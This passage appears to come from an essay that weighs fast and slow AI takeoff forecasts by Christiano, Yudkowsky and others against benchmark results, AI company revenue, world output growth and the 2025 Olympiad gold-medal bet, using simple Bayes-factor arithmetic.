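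By spring 2026, METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and until January 2026 there were only 14. With so few long tasks, a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. If AI's ability at long tasks jumped in the second half of 2026, METR's tests could easily have missed it. METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is always much shorter than the horizon and is a better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking.

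Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, has said he was mildly surprised by how smooth progress has been so far. He doesn't think this settles much, because people who predicted a jump expected it once AI could do AI research and improve itself. Someone replied that a magical threshold was unlikely between AI that does 99.99% of a person's work and AI that does all of it. Habryka is right that Yudkowsky made few predictions about the years before AI could improve itself. The record is therefore good evidence for Christiano's account of how LLMs improve, but weak evidence about the last step, and weaker still about an undiscovered algorithm.

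### A sudden rise on one test

Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into small games without explaining the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7%, less than six months later. On the Capabilities Index, the same models are much closer together:

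| Model | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

The index rose by 12 points, less than a year of ordinary progress, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose to 125 times its earlier level.

A threshold in the test could explain the difference. Suppose solving a game takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time solves about 0.5% of the games. At 94% per step it solves about 30%, and at 97.7% about 63%. Its success rate per step has risen by less than a third, but someone who looks only at finished games will think it has learned to play in six months. Real games allow more mistakes than this, but most tests have some range of ability over which scores climb quickly. Developers may also have trained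 their models for this kind of game once the test was available.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls, for instance, how the model keeps track of earlier moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Anyone who compared that figure with the 0.5% from March would mistake the effect of the harness for an improvement in the model.

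This makes ARC-AGI-3 poor evidence that ability itself has jumped, but the rise still matters. Yudkowsky says self-driving cars have the same kind of threshold. If most valuable jobs are like these games, AI could improve steadily on the index and still become useful quite suddenly. If most jobs consist of separate tasks that AI can take over one at a time, its usefulness should rise more like the index.

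The result also challenges Byrnes's view that LLMs are bad at figuring out things they haven't seen before, since an unfamiliar game with no instructions seems to test that directly. He can answer that a short game doesn't require building up new knowledge for months, which is where he expects LLMs to fail.

### Christiano's revenue test

In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano suggested judging the two views by how much money AI makes. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, takeoff comes while they are still earning less than that. He put the possible figure between $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, and $10 trillion. He gave each of the six factors of ten in that range the same probability, as a rough way of expressing ignorance.

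When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed through two of the six without a takeoff. The fast view gave this only a two-thirds chance, while the slow view treated it as certain, so the evidence favours a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. In general, if revenue is *R* dollars a year,

factor = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ *R*)

At $100 billion, revenue has used up two-thirds of the range, and the factor is 3.

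Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion within two or three years. It grew faster. Figures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) imply that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $20 billion in 2025.

Anthropic's run rate, the revenue it would earn in a year if recent sales continued, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion, for a combined total of about $131 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, and four such quarters would bring in a lower total of about $108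 billion. The OpenAI quarterly figure comes from an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the two companies have counted revenue differently.

These uncertainties hardly affect the result, because the calculation uses a logarithm. The factor is 3.1 at $108 billion and 3.2 at $131 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual figure was about $70 billion before a revision that partly reflected different accounting. Using the older figure would raise the factor only to 3.3.

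A factor of 3.2 raises even odds of a slow takeoff to a 76% chance. Someone who was 90% sure of a fast takeoff would still be 74% sure of it. Christiano had already counted the first $1 billion in 2023, so the growth since then contributes a factor of only about 2. Greenblatt's factor of two for the investment boom rests on much of the same evidence, so multiplying it by this one would count that evidence twice.

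### Who predicted what about revenue

Byrnes rejected the calculation because he had never made the prediction Christiano attributed to him. He compared his belief in a fast takeoff to plate tectonics and to the law of conservation of energy. A physicist can use conservation of energy to predict how much energy tritium releases when it decays, but not its half-life. It would be silly to claim that the law gives equal probability to every half-life from a tiny fraction of a second to the age of the universe, and then to lower the law's score when someone measures the real one.

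He also thought the early revenue had been obvious in advance. People spend about $60 billion a year on translation, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. Hardly anyone who believed in a fast takeoff would have predicted that AI couldn't earn $1 billion a year before the takeoff. If so, reaching $1 billion shouldn't count against them.

This second objection matters more than any dispute about accounting, because the result depends heavily on where the range starts:

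| Where AI's revenue might stop on the fast view | Share of the range used up at $131 billion | Factor towards a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 69% | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 59% | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 53% | 2.1 |
| $60 billion to $10 trillion | 15% | 1.2 |

Christiano suggested the upper limit of $100 trillion as a more generous choice. The last row is based on the assumption that everyone expected AI to earn at least as much as the whole translation industry.

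Byrnes had suggested that LLMs might become about as important as cars or the internet and then level off. Christiano still wanted to know how likely Byrnes thought they were to level off at earnings of $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion. If Byrnes put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he would need to explain why AI could earn the first amount but not the second. Christiano also denied that the early uses were obvious, since he hadn't known beforehand whether a model trained to imitate people could answer customers' questions or help software engineers.

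Christiano accepted that, until a fast takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only count against one. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end in exactly ten years, while Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any time before then. If the world is still there after six years, Alice's view has gained on Bob's by a factor of 2.5. Bob's view could not have gained while the world survived. Christiano allowed Byrnes one exception. If brain-like AGI is likely to arrive within about ten years, LLMs may not have time to earn trillions first, and their revenue would then be weak evidence.

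Byrnes is right that nobody should get credit for predicting the first few billion dollars. A factor of about 2 is easier to defend than a factor of 3, and it would rise quickly if revenue did. If revenue reached $1 trillion, even the range that starts at $60 billion would give a factor of 2.2.

If recent growth continued, that would happen soon. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. At 4.7-fold a year, $131 billion would become $1 trillion in about 16 months and $10 trillion in less than three years.

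But growth had slowed by the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, compared with more than 140% in the second, and the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's run rate did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its projections. Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190–200 billion, according to PYMNTS. If the other companies have similar plans, AI revenue in 2028 will still be far below the tens of trillions that Christiano's view requires before growth becomes explosive.

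Revenue may also be the wrong measure. Christiano thought spending could be more reliable, because companies may use AI themselves instead of selling it. The $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would give a factor of about 5. However, some of that money isn't for general AI, and investors spend it because they expect AI to be valuable later, and they may be wrong.

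### No four-year doubling yet

The revenue of AI companies supports Christiano's view, but the growth of world output so far doesn't. Output has to grow by 19% a year to double in four years, and it is still growing at roughly 3%. The $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn in a year is less than 0.2% of world output in 2019.

A four-year doubling can still come first. If output grows by 3% a year through 2026, we can work out how fast it must grow afterwards:

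| First one-year doubling begins in January | Years over which output must double first | Growth needed each year from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024–2027 | 83% |
| 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% |
| 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% |
| 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

The first two rows would break Christiano's other rule, which requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Even in the last row, growth would have to become about six times as fast almost immediately. The criterion is much easier to meet if the explosive growth comes in 2040.

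In a discussion of OpenAI's o3, Kokotajlo said that he still expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and that recent progress had made him more confident because it brought superintelligence closer. He expects world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems won't have time to spread through the economy and double output first.

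Habryka agrees, and was willing to bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's main predictions would fail. He thinks developers are scaling up AI much faster than it is producing economic value, and that automated research will widen the gap. He said he would be surprised, though not very surprised, if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster.

Rapid progress is mixed evidence for Christiano's view. Each new model earns more than the last, as he expected, but each also shortens the time left for a four-year doubling of world output. In 2021 Christiano thought it unlikely that AI would improve smoothly and still advance too fast for the physical economy to keep up. Kokotajlo and Habryka now consider something like this the most likely outcome. If they are right, Yudkowsky's prediction about output will come true, but it could do so without a jump in ability.

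Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the economy responding almost immediately to superintelligence. If AI passed the best humans in 2028 but needed several years to build enough factories and power stations, output might double between 2028 and 2032 and again in 2033. This would count as a slow takeoff under the four-year criterion, even though the world had changed very little before superintelligence arrived. Christiano had in mind a takeoff in which the world changes a great deal before then.

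One participant in a later discussion argued that it is too early to tell whether takeoff will be slow, because AI has had no visible effect on world output and so takeoff in Christiano's sense hasn't started. Another thought it had started in an unexpected form, with AI that isn't AGI but is already better than most people in some fields and speeds up programming and mathematics.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) suggested how he and Yudkowsky could settle a bet on the criterion before the end of the world. Yudkowsky would win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that AI research would lead to an explosion before the economy had time to grow quickly. Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Neither condition has been met, but researchers might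 be able to recognise the second from measurements of AI research, without waiting for economic statistics.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did record different odds on one question with an early deadline, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a yearly competition for school pupils, with six difficult problems. In late 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

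In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified only Google's result, because OpenAI hadn't entered and had tested its model itself. Forecasters on the prediction site Manifold had been unsure whether any AI that existed by the end of 2025 would count. Christiano said in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the competition. The question resolved "yes" that December, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

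Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained one bit of credit, which means that someone who trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later moved this rule to a footnote, after a reader called it far too strong for a question neither man had thought much about. The reader suggested a factor of about 1.05 in Yudkowsky's favour.

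Christiano had also listed the bet's limits as evidence in advance. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result wouldn't reveal much about the nature of intelligence. They had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on the problem, and its economic value was low, so his expectation of smooth progress in crowded and profitable fields didn't apply. If large companies took an interest and success then came suddenly, it would look rather like AlphaGo.

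Other people also thought a gold medal was more likely than either man did. One reader put it at 30%, and another placed a bet that lowered the Manifold market's probability from 58% to 40% soon after it opened. Someone could expect the result without believing in a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's 16% was also closer to Christiano's 8% than to the market's estimate.

The choice of problems made the result even less informative. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) relies mainly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or lower, and Google had already announced in May that a model had solved one rated 30 from an American competition. The sixth was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000, and neither model found the right answer. A more typical set would have included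 a second hard problem, and the models could have missed the gold medal if they had failed to solve it. They did show that they could write five complete proofs without a logical gap, but Epoch AI saw this as a gain in reliability and found no sign of a new ability.

Christiano had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. If we then divide the odds by 2 or 3 to account for the growth in AI revenue, the probability falls to between 25% and 33%, close to his original 30%.
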